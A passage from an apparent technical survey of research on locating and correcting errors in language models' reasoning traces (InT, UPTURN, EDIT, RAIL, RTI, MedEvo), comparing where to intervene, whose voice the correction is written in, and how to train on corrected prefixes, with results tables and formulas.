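| 3 | I'll go through the cases by how many extra coins the first child gets. | 0.70 |
| 4 | If the first child gets 0 extra, the other three can share 6 in 28 ways. | 0.65 |
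| 5 | If the first child gets 1 extra, the other three can share 5 in 20 ways. | 0.40 |
| 6 | For 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 extra, the numbers are 15, 10, 6, 3 and 1. | 0.40 |
| 7 | The total is 28 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 83. | 0.05 |

The first critical error is step 5, because three children can share 5 coins in 21 ways.

Step 3 is true, but it makes an error more likely because the solver has to do seven counts instead of one. A corrector who looks for the cause of the mistake would replace step 3 with the formula for sharing six coins among four children.

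The largest fall in prefix value is at step 7. Before that, the solver can still correct the 20, which doesn't fit the pattern of the other numbers, but it rarely goes back once it has added them up. The largest fall therefore shows where the error becomes hard to recover from, which may be well after the step that introduced it. Resampling step 7 would usually give 83 again, because the wrong 20 is still in the prefix.

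A selector trained to find the prefix with the best chance of success would keep steps 1 and 2, which have a value of 0.90. The earlier prompt for Gemini accepted any step that the corrector could usefully rewrite, so it would allow any step from 3 to 7. Rewriting step 3, 4 or 5 would prevent the error, and rewriting step 6 or 7 could still recover from it.

Yang and colleagues intervene at the first error because a failed attempt can't become correct unless that error is corrected. The 20 in step 5 does need correcting, but the intervention could go before or after it. A better method at step 3 would avoid the 20, and a step added after step 5 to challenge the 20 would correct it.

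Rules based on prefix values also need many samples. With 20 continuations per prefix, the difference between two neighbouring values has a standard error of about 0.12 to 0.15 here, so a second measurement could easily show the largest fall at step 5 instead of step 7. On very hard problems, the values may not fall at all. In Yang and colleagues' main test, continuations almost never succeeded, even from the prefix before the error. The prefix values then give almost no information about where the trace went wrong, though a corrector with a reference solution can still pick out a step.

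### How late the first errors come

Yang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro locate the first error in failed traces, and its position varied widely. They report in one part of the paper that "more than 60%" of first errors came after the 50th step, and in another that "over 70%" did. Both can be true, but the exact share is uncertain. Either way, most of these traces begin with dozens of steps that need no correction.

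This limits the value of help given at the start. The opening of a reference solution can suggest a method, but it can't correct an error the model makes in the 120th step.

Late errors can still have early causes. In the coin example, a hint to use the formula would have prevented the mistake in step 5 by making that step unnecessary. The 50th step is also not very late in a long trace, since it is only a fifth of the way through a trace of 250 steps.

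### How few positions matter

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, looked for the points where a weak model departs from a strong one. The weak model was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has had no training in long reasoning, and the strong one was Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on. At each token of the weak model's text, they calculated a disagreement score:

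$$s_t = -\sum_v p_{\text{weak}}(v)\,\log p_{\text{strong}}(v)$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$. The score is high when the strong model considers the weak model's likely choices improbable.

A small share of the tokens accounted for most of the disagreement. The 1% of tokens with the highest scores were most common about 5% of the way through a response, and by the 20% point they were hardly more common than expected by chance. Words that Shen and colleagues classed as planning made up 1.9% of all tokens but 14.1% of this top 1%.

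They then let the strong model write a single token wherever the score was high, both overall and compared with the tokens just before it. The weak model wrote everything else. Averages over six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Where the strong model writes | Share of tokens it writes | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
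| The start of the response | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| High disagreement | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| High disagreement | about 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |

Choosing the positions well helped more than a sixfold increase in the number of tokens. Having the strong model write the whole start of the response gave no better average accuracy than scattering its tokens at random, so intervening early was not enough. Across 400 problems, the interventions corrected 152 wrong results and made only 3 right ones wrong.

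The early peaks don't necessarily conflict with the late first errors that Yang and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. A planning word can lead the solver to a poor method without stating anything false, as in step 3 of the coin trace, and the first false statement may come much later.

The early peaks could also have more mundane explanations. In one of the printed examples, the weak model answers the question and then repeats the same solution indefinitely, so all the real decisions are near the beginning. The score also rises when the weak model is merely uncertain, whether or not it is about to make a mistake. The study is therefore good evidence that a few positions matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that the errors of a modern reasoning model start early. Finding errors this way also takes a lot of compute, because both models have to process every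 token.

### Training a selector on what succeeds

Jeon and colleagues train a selector to find a good place to cut each failed trace. Their method, UPTURN, keeps the text before the cut, adds a new user turn with the same instruction for every trace, "Resolve this concisely.", and lets the solver continue. Putting the instruction in a user turn worked better than putting it in the solver's own text.

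Measuring prefix values at ten points with 16 continuations each takes 160 continuations per trace. The selector replaces this with a prediction:

1. A frozen copy of Qwen3-0.6B reads the problem and the failed trace, and produces a list of 1,024 numbers at each paragraph break.
2. A small network with about 130,000 parameters turns each list into a score, and the scores become probabilities of cutting at each break.
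3. During training, the selector samples eight cuts from a failed trace, and the solver writes eight continuations from each. The reward for a cut is the share of its continuations that reach the right answer.
4. Training makes a cut more likely if its reward is above the average for that trace, and less likely if it is below.

This is GRPO applied to cuts instead of whole attempts. The reward is the prefix value with the instruction added, so the selector learns where the solver can continue successfully, but it isn't trained to find false steps. The method needs no reference solutions or step labels. Because Qwen3-0.6B reads from left to right, the selector scores each break using only the text before it and can't compare that text with the mistake that follows. The method also shares a weakness with GRPO, since the selector learns nothing from a trace if the continuations from every cut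 fail.

In one failed trace, Qwen3-4B had to find the side of a hexagon from the triangle formed by extending three of the hexagon's sides. The original attempt got stuck rechecking its own reasoning. The selector kept the first 17% of the trace, and after the instruction the solver reached the right answer, 80.

When the system is in use, nobody knows which attempts are wrong, so a gate, another small network with 66,000 parameters, uses the text up to the final answer to estimate how likely that answer is to be right. Jeon and colleagues trained the gate on 2,874 labelled attempts by Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and used it unchanged with all the other solvers. UPTURN corrects any attempt with an estimate below 0.4 and any attempt without an answer. Replacing the gate with perfect knowledge of which attempts were wrong raised average accuracy only from 55.3% to 55.9%.

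The main test compared 32 plain attempts per problem with 16 attempts in which UPTURN corrected each flagged one once. Averages over six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Solver | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, UPTURN | Coverage, plain | Coverage, UPTURN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 56.2% | 61.1% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 58.3% | 60.5% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 49.5% | 28.8% | 70.3% |
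| QwQ-32B | 45.7% | 57.2% | 63.8% | 68.7% |

Both methods could generate up to 32 times per problem, but comparing their average accuracy is unfair to the plain method. Extra independent attempts don't raise its average, while UPTURN uses them to replace bad attempts. A fairer comparison has the gate pick the most promising answer from each set. Accuracy was then 52.0% for plain attempts and 63.0% for UPTURN, a gain of 11.0 points, compared with 18.2 for average accuracy. UPTURN's higher coverage is stronger evidence that it helps, because the plain method had the advantage of 32 final answers to UPTURN's 16.

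Jeon and colleagues isolated the effect of position by keeping the gate the same and replacing the flagged attempts in four ways: with a fresh attempt, or with the instruction at the start, at a random paragraph break or at the learned position. The learned position gave the best average results. Selectors trained on one solver's traces also worked on another's, with an average gain of 17.2 points, compared with 18.2 for a solver's own selector. Perhaps good places to cut are recognisable from the text alone, or perhaps many cuts are good enough. Failed traces had a median of only five paragraph breaks, so even a random choice would often have been close to the best one.

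### Failures that were only unfinished

Many of the failed attempts in these tests may have run out of tokens without making a mistake that mattered. Jeon and colleagues limited each attempt to 8,192 tokens, which is short for reasoning models on competition problems. They don't report how many failures hit this limit, but their other figures suggest that a large share did. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B averaged about 7,700 tokens per attempt and got 32.6% of attempts right.

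Doubling the limit raised the accuracy of plain attempts by more than 20 points for the three solvers in that test. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B had failed 58% to 59% of attempts at the original limit, so at least a third of their failures apparently needed only more room. For the DeepSeek model, the corresponding share was at least a quarter. UPTURN's advantage shrank as the limit rose:

| Solver | Gain at 8,192 tokens | Gain at twice the limit | Gain at three times the limit |
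|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.1 points | 5.3 points | none |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9 points | 5.0 points | none |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 30.3 points | 18.2 points | 7.0 points |

Much of the benefit therefore came from getting the solver to finish, and an instruction to be concise would help with that. For the DeepSeek model, the inserted text also included an empty thinking section, which probably made the model go straight to its answer. The selector was trained only at the lowest limit, so one trained on longer traces might still help at higher limits.

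The prefix and the continuation share the token limit, so a continuation from an early cut has more tokens left than one from a late cut. Some of the sharp fall in prefix value along these traces may therefore come from having fewer tokens left, not from any particular wrong step. The selector may also have learned to cut early partly because early cuts leave more tokens.

### Following the model's belief about the answer

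If a task has only a few possible answers, you can see where reasoning goes wrong with less compute by looking at what the model would answer if it had to stop after each step. *EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that marks students' exam answers against an official mark scheme.

After each step $k$, they add the words that normally introduce the final mark and read the model's probability for every possible mark. The average of the marks, weighted by these probabilities, is the expected mark $\hat{m}_k$. If the correct mark is $m^*$, the shift caused by step $k$ is

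$$\Delta_k = |\hat{m}_{k-1} - m^*| - |\hat{m}_k - m^*|$$

Suppose an answer deserves 4 marks, and the expected mark falls from 3.5 to 2.2 when the model rejects two correct phrases because their wording differs from the mark scheme. The error grows from 0.5 to 1.8, so the shift is −1.3. EDIT shortlists the steps with the most negative shifts. It then moves a step up the list if hiding the mark scheme, hiding the student's answer and hiding the earlier reasoning each makes little difference to how well the model can predict that step, which suggests that the step has little basis in any of them.

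Wu and colleagues tested this choice with the same corrector and four continuations per rewritten step, so that only the location differed. The table shows how often at least one continuation reached the correct mark:

| How the step was chosen | Biology | History |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from similar positions in the trace | 30.0% | 16.6% |
| Most harmful shift | 32.7% | 17.1% |
| Most harmful shift, with the check on the step's basis | 33.5% | 22.0% |

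The differences are modest, and in biology a random step did nearly as well. These traces are short, with about five step boundaries in biology, so a random choice has a good chance of helping. On the history set, training without the location method lowered agreement with the correct marks from 0.863 to 0.820 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The full EDIT method, with further reinforcement learning, averaged 0.794 on three public exam subjects, compared with 0.731 for a version of Yang and colleagues' method using the same 8-billion-parameter model. That comparison is weaker evidence about where to intervene, because EDIT also gives its corrector a checklist and uses a different reward.

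The model tended to pick an earlier step to rewrite than EDIT, which often picked one in the middle or near the end. Wu and colleagues point out that the model usually combines its judgments into a mark in these later steps. The belief may therefore change most when an earlier mistake takes effect, as the prefix value did when the coin solver added up its numbers. Even the full method produced no usable correction for 62.8% of wrong biology markings and 76.4% of wrong history markings.

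Applying this to mathematics would be difficult, because the problems usually don't come with a short list of possible answers. Halfway through a long derivation, the model may also be unable to make a meaningful prediction of the result, even if its reasoning is sound.

### Branching where the outcome is uncertain

The best place to continue from in training may not be the one most likely to lead to success. If every continuation succeeds, GRPO learns as little as it does when they all fail. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing What Policies Learn From*, therefore look for points where extra continuations would make the results more varied. They call this recoverability, although it isn't the chance of recovering from an error. For a group of attempts $Y$ with rewards $R(y_i)$ and average reward $\bar{R}$, they measure the variance

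$$I(Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_i \bigl(R(y_i) - \bar{R}\bigr)^2$$

The recoverability of a point is the expected increase in this variance from branching there. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is largest when half of the attempts succeed. In the coin example, continuations after step 2 would have a variance of 0.09, and those after step 5 would have a variance of 0.24. A method designed to produce varied rewards might therefore branch after the mistake, where some continuations recover and others don't. For a similar reason, Kim and colleagues chose prefixes of failed traces from which about half of the continuations succeeded.

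The RAIL method samples extra continuations from selected points in a trace instead of writing a correction. It considers points where the model is uncertain about what to do next, and a small predictor estimates the gain from branching at each one with different numbers of continuations and different amounts of sampling randomness. RAIL branches only if the predicted gain is high enough. The predictor keeps learning during training, because a point that was useful to branch from early on may stop being useful as the model improves.

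Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to carry out tasks with tools. On operating-system tasks, RAIL reached a 33.3% success rate with an average of 10.9 rollouts per task. GRPO reached 27.5% with 32 rollouts. AEPO, which branches at uncertain points without predicting the gain, reached 31.1% with 12.4. RAIL also had the highest overall success rate on the database, shopping and data-analysis benchmarks. These comparisons don't show how much the choice of location contributes, since RAIL also adjusts the number of continuations and the randomness.

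### What a wrong location costs

Cutting a trace too early discards correct steps, and the solver may make new mistakes when it redoes them. If each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, a solver that redoes 50 correct steps has a 61% chance of making no new errors. But redoing steps also lets the solver choose a better method, which may be one reason why keeping the correct prefix gave no advantage over a fresh attempt on Yang and colleagues' hardest problems.

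An early replacement step also has to prevent the error rather than correct it. At step 5 of the coin trace, the corrector only has to change 20 to 21. At step 3, the solver hasn't made that mistake yet, so the corrector must either suggest another method or warn about a later calculation.

A cut that comes too late leaves the solver with the mistake and any steps built on it. In the coin example, the value is still 0.65 one step before the error but only 0.05 after the total. SRPO's continuations in the programming test also succeeded less often when the cut came after the error. For resampling, it is therefore sensible to cut a little early when the error's location is uncertain, at least on problems the solver can sometimes solve. If the cut has to be late, the corrector should dispute the error explicitly.

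Correcting an attempt that was already right can also make it wrong, though UPTURN's results suggest that the average loss of accuracy is small. At the usual threshold, the gate flagged 79% of attempts but only about 63% were wrong, so UPTURN redid at least 16% of all attempts unnecessarily. When Jeon and colleagues raised the threshold so that UPTURN redid every attempt, average accuracy fell only from 55.3% to 55.2%. The solver evidently tends to get the same problems right again, which fits Iwase and colleagues' finding that correct answers recur more often than wrong ones.

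Intervening did more harm where most answers were already right. In another test, the DeepSeek model first wrote a short reflection on each flagged attempt and solved the problem again, using up to twice the usual number of tokens. These revised solutions averaged 87.0% on MATH500. Applying UPTURN to them lowered accuracy to 82.0% but raised it on the harder AIME problems. Jeon and colleagues attribute the loss to cuts inside solutions that were already correct, where a new continuation can only lower accuracy.

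## Whose voice the correction should be written in

After choosing where the correction goes, the corrector has to decide how to word it and whose part of the conversation to put it in. Yang and colleagues write it as the solver's own next thought. Jeon and colleagues send an instruction as a new user message, and found that the same instruction had little effect when they put it inside the reasoning.

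### One correction in three voices

Suppose the corrector keeps steps 1 and 2 of the shirt trace. The same correction can then take three forms:

| Voice | Text | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| The solver's thought | *A quarter of 40 is 10, since 4 × 10 = 40, so the discount is 10 dollars.* | In the reasoning, as step 3 |
| A teacher's comment | *You need a quarter of 40, which is 10, since 4 × 10 = 40, so your discount is 10 dollars.* | In the reasoning, as step 3 |
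| A user's instruction | *Take 10 dollars as the discount, since 4 × 10 = 40 and a quarter of 40 is therefore 10.* | In a new message, after the solver's text |

The comment and the instruction are both worded as if an outsider wrote them, but the comment appears in the middle of the solver's reasoning. Wording and placement are therefore separate choices, although experiments often change both at once.

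The choice of version also affects what the solver writes next. After its own thought, the solver would probably go on to the price of 30 dollars. After the comment, it might do the same or answer the teacher, because "you" is unusual in the middle of a model's reasoning. After the user's message, it starts a new response and may work through the whole problem again.

### Reasons to write as the solver

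Solvers seem to follow text more readily when it looks like their own. In experiments by Yang, Lee and colleagues, the larger models often continued from a planted passage even though they identified it as unhelpful when asked about it directly. Although this tendency makes solvers vulnerable to wrong text, it also helps them follow a correction written in their own style.

The solver can also carry on without a break, with its thinking still open and the notation and results in the prefix still available. In their earlier prompt to Gemini, Yang and colleagues explicitly required that the student be able to continue naturally from the rewritten step.

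A third reason to write the correction in the solver's own voice is that it should help with training. A solver working alone will never receive a teacher's comment, but it can learn to write the right step itself. This should be easier if the step is close to what it would write anyway.

The corrector doesn't always write in the solver's voice. In the printed example about sequences that never repeat, the new step includes the question "Can you think of a way to construct such a sequence?", which addresses the student. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they give the corrector the role of a teacher providing guidance, but also ask for the student's perspective. The self-check has no question about voice, so the draft could pass it.

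The lapse may be harmless. People ask themselves questions while they think, and a solver that takes the question as its own will look for such a sequence. One example doesn't show how common these lapses are. Yang and colleagues argue for the student's voice, but they didn't compare a student's and a teacher's wording of the same step.

### The same words in the reasoning and in a user's message

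Chat models read a conversation as a series of turns. Markers show where each turn begins and ends, and whether it belongs to the user or the model. If $c$ is the added text, Jeon and colleagues have the solver continue from one of two inputs:

$$\text{user}[\,x\,]\;\;\text{solver}[\,y_{<s},\,c$$

$$\text{user}[\,x\,]\;\;\text{solver}[\,y_{<s}\,]\;\;\text{user}[\,c\,]\;\;\text{solver}[$$

The open bracket marks the turn the solver is still writing. In the upper input, the inline format, $c$ is the latest part of the solver's own unfinished text. In the lower input, the system closes the solver's turn, adds $c$ as a message from the user and opens a new turn for the solver.

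Jeon and colleagues first tried both formats on the failed Qwen3-4B attempts whose prefix values they had measured at ten cuts. They added reflection words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", longer instructions to solve the problem differently, and unrelated words such as "turtle" and "banana". Placed inline, all these texts gave success rates close to the rate with nothing added. The same text in a user turn raised the rate substantially. These results appear in charts without exact values, so the ranking of the two formats is clearer than the size of the difference.

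Jeon and colleagues trained a separate position selector for the inline format, with everything else unchanged, to test whether badly chosen cuts explained the weak inline results. Inline text still produced smaller gains in accuracy and coverage than a user turn for every solver they tested.

On the hexagon problem, the solver started from the same prefix each time. With no added text, it kept rechecking its work. With "Resolve this concisely." inline, it went back to thinking about how to build the hexagon and got the answer wrong. When the same words came from the user, it restated the problem, worked through it step by step and reached the right answer.

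Jeon and colleagues suggest that a few words added after thousands of tokens of reasoning may look like more of the same reasoning, whereas a user turn presents them as an instruction from outside. Another of their tests, which changed only the message and kept the cuts and the user turn the same, complicates this explanation. Every message, including "Turtle." and an empty one, improved average accuracy over plain attempts for all three solvers tested. An empty message contains no instruction, so the new turn itself must provide part of the benefit.

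The wording still mattered within the user turn. The phrase "Resolve this concisely." gave the highest accuracy and corrected the largest share of failed attempts, but it had an advantage because the selector that chose the cuts had been trained with it.

Starting a new turn changes the apparent speaker, and it may also lead the solver to finish sooner. If the cut falls inside the solver's thinking, the system ends the thinking before it closes the turn, and the solver then begins a new response with the old attempt in view. Finishing sooner is very useful under a tight token limit, and UPTURN's advantage over plain attempts shrank as the limit rose. The comparison between inline text and a user turn used the lowest limit, so the difference might be smaller at higher limits.

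Comparing UPTURN with AlphaOne, a 2025 method that inserts reflection words during generation, gives only weak support for the same conclusion about voice, because AlphaOne also had to start again from the problem in this test, while UPTURN kept part of the failed attempt. Averaged over three solvers, UPTURN scored 59.8% and AlphaOne 32.6% when each correction could use up to 8,192 new tokens. With twice as many, the scores were 62.2% and 55.0%.

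### Whether the findings conflict

The texts that did little inline were short and general enough to follow any problem, like "Wait" or "Try different way." A replacement step supplies a specific idea, such as the Fibonacci word in the example about sequences. In the main test by Yang and colleagues, the solver's own replacement steps rescued more than twice as many problems as continuing from the same prefixes with no added text. Text inside the reasoning can therefore redirect a solver if it contains something the solver can use.

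Content also mattered when voice and placement stayed the same. When the corrector had no reference solution, it followed the same format, but its steps rescued far fewer problems. Voice doesn't explain the weak inline results of Jeon and colleagues either. "Wait" and "Hmm" sound like a solver, while "Try different way." sounds like someone else, but all three had about equally little effect.

General phrases can still work inline when they restart reasoning that has apparently ended. In the experiments by Yang, Lee and colleagues, adding "But wait, let me think again" after a planted wrong solution recovered part of the lost accuracy. Jeon and colleagues recount that *s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) improved accuracy by adding "wait" when a model tried to stop. Halfway through a trace, the solver will continue anyway. The printed hexagon attempt already contains "Wait" many times,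 so one more is unlikely to change its direction. The s1 method also gives the model extra tokens, whereas Jeon and colleagues kept the total length fixed.

An outside instruction doesn't always work. Yang, Lee and colleagues used the prompt to tell the solver to look for mistakes and correct them, but this helped little. That instruction came before the flawed reasoning and didn't interrupt it. A user turn comes after the kept reasoning and ends it, which may be why it works better.

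Specific comments can also help when they are placed outside the reasoning. In the Thought-ICS experiments by Samanta and colleagues, adding the solver's own comments about its error to the prompt nearly doubled the gain for GPT-OSS-120B. The findings are compatible because a specific correction gives the solver information it lacked, while a new user turn seems to help it leave an unproductive line of reasoning.

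None of these studies compares the same problem-specific correction inside the reasoning and in a user turn, though the experiment would be simple. Both versions would need the same facts and the same prefix, as in the shirt table, and a token limit high enough for the solver to finish. A control with an empty user message would show how much of any gain came from the new turn alone. A specific correction in a user turn might combine both benefits, or the solver might lose useful progress by starting its response again.

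### General and specific hints in the same place

*MedEvo* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares general and specific hints in the inline format. The solvers answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. An outside model, GPT-5.6-sol, reads a failed attempt without seeing the correct answer. It finds the first error that matters, marks the last valid step before it and classifies the error as a misread image, faulty reasoning, a confusion between diagnoses or a gap in knowledge.

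It then writes a short hint suited to that kind of error. For a misread image, the hint may direct the solver back to a particular region without describing what is there. The system turns the hint into a natural-language cue and adds it to the kept prefix inside the solver's unfinished turn. The solver writes everything after the cue, so the corrected reasoning is in its own style.

Wang and colleagues tested several versions with Qwen3.5-9B, allowing up to five continuations for each failed attempt:

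| What the solver receives and rewrites | Repair success | Accuracy after training on the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No hint, whole solution rewritten | 36.7% | 61.16% |
| Hint, whole solution rewritten | 57.8% | 63.20% |
| General hint, continuation from the prefix | 64.5% | 64.20% |
| Hint suited to the error, continuation from the prefix | 71.8% | 67.22% |

The last two rows differ only in the hint, so specific wording raised repair success by 7.3 points and accuracy after training by 3.0 points. Accuracy was 65.57% before training, so training on repairs made with general hints made the solver slightly less accurate. The table doesn't include a continuation from the prefix without a hint, so it doesn't show whether the general hint was better than no hint.

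MedEvo's checks don't fully enforce the solver's style. They measure how well a repair suits the solver only on the text after the cue, with the cue removed. But the cue stays in the training text, so the solver also learns the outsider's wording. Having the solver write most of the text helped only slightly at first. After one round of training, MedEvo scored 67.22%, compared with 66.93% after training on complete explanations by a larger model. Two more rounds, with questions chosen to target remaining weaknesses, raised the score to 69.12%.

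### Making a correction match the solver

A stricter system comes from Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Time Intervention*. Rollout-Time Intervention, or RTI, trains agents that use tools, for example to plan routes on a map or help customers of a phone company. If all eight attempts at a task fail, the system runs another attempt and checks it step by step. The solver model itself plays three roles:

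1. The validator compares the latest step with what the task requires and flags it only if it is likely to ruin the attempt.
2. The corrector rewrites a flagged step. It sees the original draft as a sample of the solver's style, and must match its manner of reasoning, level of detail and habits of expression. The change should seem like a natural development of the solver's thinking and leave the correct parts alone.
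3. The verifier rejects a correction that reveals hidden information, invents a tool's result, uses the wrong settings for a tool or isn't a reasonable next step.

In one example, a customer in France can't send picture messages. The agent tries to run a network check that only the customer can run on their phone. In the corrected reasoning, the agent still plans to check the network, but notes that the customer has to do it and asks them to run the check and report back.

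A correction in the solver's voice can still fail if it contains information the solver couldn't have. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction to conceal hidden information, the corrector wrote a reply that began "I've checked your account and line settings, John". This sounds like an ordinary customer-service agent, but the customer had never given that name. The reasoning also mentioned an internal line number and a data-usage figure that had not appeared in the conversation, and the verifier rejected the correction. Even when the corrector had the full set of instructions, the verifier rejected 41% of its corrections (3,573 of 8,739) during training on the phone-company tasks.

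A correction that passes the verifier must also pass a numerical test. The system removes the corrector's special instructions and measures how surprising the new step is to the solver, given only what the solver could see. For a step of $n$ tokens, the measure is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(\tilde{y}_s) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(\tilde{y}_{s,i} \mid x, y_{<s}, \tilde{y}_{s,<i})\right)$$

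RTI keeps the correction if its perplexity under the solver is at most 5, which means that the geometric mean of the solver's token probabilities is at least 20%. Because the test uses an average, a correction can still change the direction of the reasoning. If nine tokens have a probability of 90% and the tenth has only 0.1%, the perplexity is about 2.2, so the step passes. If every token has a probability of 15%, the perplexity is 6.7 and the step fails. A surprising idea in familiar language therefore passes more easily than a whole passage in an unfamiliar style.

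Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with and without these checks and measured how often it succeeded on its first attempt at new tasks:

| Training | Route planning | Phone company |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no corrections | 35.33% | 36.84% |
| RTI without the verifier | 26.00% | 38.60% |
| RTI without the perplexity limit | 50.00% | 54.39% |
| Full RTI | 57.33% | 61.40% |

Without the verifier, the corrections were almost useless on the phone tasks and harmful in route planning. This is strong evidence for checking corrections, but the verifier's written criteria concern hidden information and sensible actions, with little about style. The perplexity limit more directly tests whether a correction resembles the solver's writing. Removing it lowered scores by about 7 points on each benchmark (11 of 150 route-planning tasks and 8 of 114 phone tasks). In route planning, a limit of 5 gave better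 final results than 20, but it also did better than the stricter limit of 3, because a low limit also discards useful corrections.

Neither comparison removes only the instruction to imitate the solver. The corrected text may not have matched the drafts closely anyway. Corrected attempts averaged 1,097 characters and the originals 2,045, although the corrector was supposed to match the draft's level of detail. Part of that difference could come from repetition in the failed attempts.

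Comparing correctors provides further evidence that models learn more easily from familiar text. On a benchmark of 20 difficult agent tasks, Qwen3.5-9B did better after training on its own corrections than on those of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger model from the same family. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's corrections being less like what the solver would write. In the mathematics experiments of Yang and colleagues, however, a larger corrector rescued more problems than the solver did. Yang and colleagues measured whether the solver could continue successfully from a correction, while Chen and colleagues measured how well it worked alone after training. A larger model may write better corrections that are harder to learn from. More of its corrections may also have exceeded the perplexity limit, leaving the solver with fewer successful attempts to train on.

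## Training a model on its corrected prefixes

A replacement step helps only when there is a corrector to write it. On a new problem, the solver has no reference solution and nothing stops it at the wrong step, so it must write the right step itself. Training can teach it to do this. The corrector uses the reference solution to write the replacement, but the training example contains only the problem, the solver's own correct steps and the replacement. To make this text more probable, the solver has to predict the right step from the information it would have in a real attempt.

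### The steps of InT

Yang and colleagues call their procedure Intervention Training, or InT. It works as follows:

1. Collect problems that the solver fails in every attempt. They drew about 4,500 (4,048 in their table of results) from four mathematics collections.
2. Take a failed trace for each problem and have the same model, now with the reference solution, replace the first critical error. They discard the few replacements that contain the final answer.
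3. Sample 32 continuations from each corrected prefix and keep the replacement if at least one reaches the right answer, as happened for 1,076 problems.
4. Fine-tune the solver on the prefix and the replacement, without the continuation. Four passes over 1,076 examples in batches of 64 come to fewer than 70 updates.
5. Train the fine-tuned solver with GRPO for 400 steps, using only final answers as the reward.

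The fine-tuning prepares the solver for reinforcement learning. A group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal, but even a small rise in the success rate can be enough for one of them to succeed.

Although the method doesn't need continuations to find the error, the third step still takes about 130,000 of them, or 32 per trace.

*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) described a similar method for agents a few months earlier. A larger teacher model reads the student's whole attempt and corrects only the earliest error, and the student then redoes the rest of the task from the corrected prefix. The main difference in InT is that the solver corrects itself, using a reference solution.

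### The loss

For one training example, fine-tuning lowers

$$-\sum_{t<t^*}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \log \pi(\tilde{y}_{t^*} \mid x, y_{<t^*})$$

The sum covers the solver's own steps before the error, and the last term covers the replacement.

The paper's formula is slightly different because its sum includes the wrong step, $t^*$. Taken literally, the formula would train the solver to write that step as well as the replacement, so in the shirt example both "a quarter of 40 is 8" and "a quarter of 40 is 10" would become more likely after the same prefix. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the text and the algorithm both describe a training example made of the steps before the error, followed by the replacement.

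This loss lowers the probability of the wrong step only indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1. Step-DPO, by contrast, explicitly compares the right step with the wrong one.

### Which parts of the trace to train on

Yang and colleagues tested three choices on 235 problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems. They changed one thing at a time:

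| What the solver trains on | Problems solved, of 235 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and replacement, only if a continuation succeeded | 202 | 7.71% |
| The same, without checking continuations | 196 | 5.06% |
| The replacement without the prefix | 162 | 2.87% |
| Prefix, replacement and a successful continuation | 111 | 2.31% |

The number and source of the problems match those in the earlier trials with Gemini as the corrector, so the solver here was probably e3-1.7B rather than the 4-billion-parameter model in the main results.

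They think the prefix matters because a replacement only makes sense after the steps it was written for. If the solver doesn't also learn to write those steps, it may start the problem differently after fine-tuning and make another mistake, for which it has no correction. There are far too many possible beginnings to collect replacements for all of them.

Accuracy was a third lower without the check on continuations, even though the check added only six problems. The check removes replacements that don't lead to a correct answer, and some of these presumably contain errors or misplace the first mistake.

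Surprisingly, adding a correct continuation nearly halved the number of problems solved. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on one complete solution narrows the range of solutions the solver will try later. A simpler reason may also be that the replacement step contributes very little to the loss, because it is much shorter than a full attempt and most of the training text may come after it once the continuation is included. Only a few in a hundred continuations succeed, so the one used for training may also have reached the right answer by luck, without sound reasoning.

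Complete solutions can still be useful training material. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed the 4-billion-parameter model used in InT's main experiments part of a reference solution as a hint and had it write its own solution from the beginning. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions and on correct ones it had written without help. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model was more accurate on three competition benchmarks than the original model given reinforcement learning alone. It also did better than a model fine-tuned only on the unaided solutions before reinforcement learning.

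The two findings don't contradict each other, because Wu and colleagues never tried cutting their solutions short. Their problems were also easier on average. They counted a problem as hard if the model solved it in fewer than 4 of 16 attempts, whereas InT's problems had no successful attempts. A model that sometimes solves a problem may be better able to learn from a whole solution. Wang and colleagues also saw a small gain after training on whole repaired solutions to questions about medical images.

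### Likelihood and entropy

InT leaves most of the solver's own text in place, so its training examples should resemble what the solver would write. Yang and colleagues checked this by measuring the average negative log-likelihood per token under the untrained model, where a lower value means the model is more likely to write the text. InT's examples had the lowest value, followed by complete solutions that the solver had rewritten itself, text from DeepSeek-R1, and finally the reference solutions by humans or Gemini.

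InT's lead is partly a result of how its examples are constructed. If the solver wrote thousands of tokens of an example and the replacement adds fewer than 200, the average will be low even if the replacement is quite unusual. The measurement shows that the examples as a whole are close to on-policy, but not that the corrections are.

After fine-tuning, the solver gave replacement steps a higher average probability, including those for test problems it had not trained on. This is some of the better evidence that it learned more than the corrections in its training set. The fine-tuned solver also had a higher pass@k than the original at every $k$ from 16 to 1,024, on 32 randomly chosen training problems and 32 from IMO-AnswerBench, a benchmark of problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

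The reason for preferring familiar text concerns entropy, which measures how spread out the model's choice of next token is:

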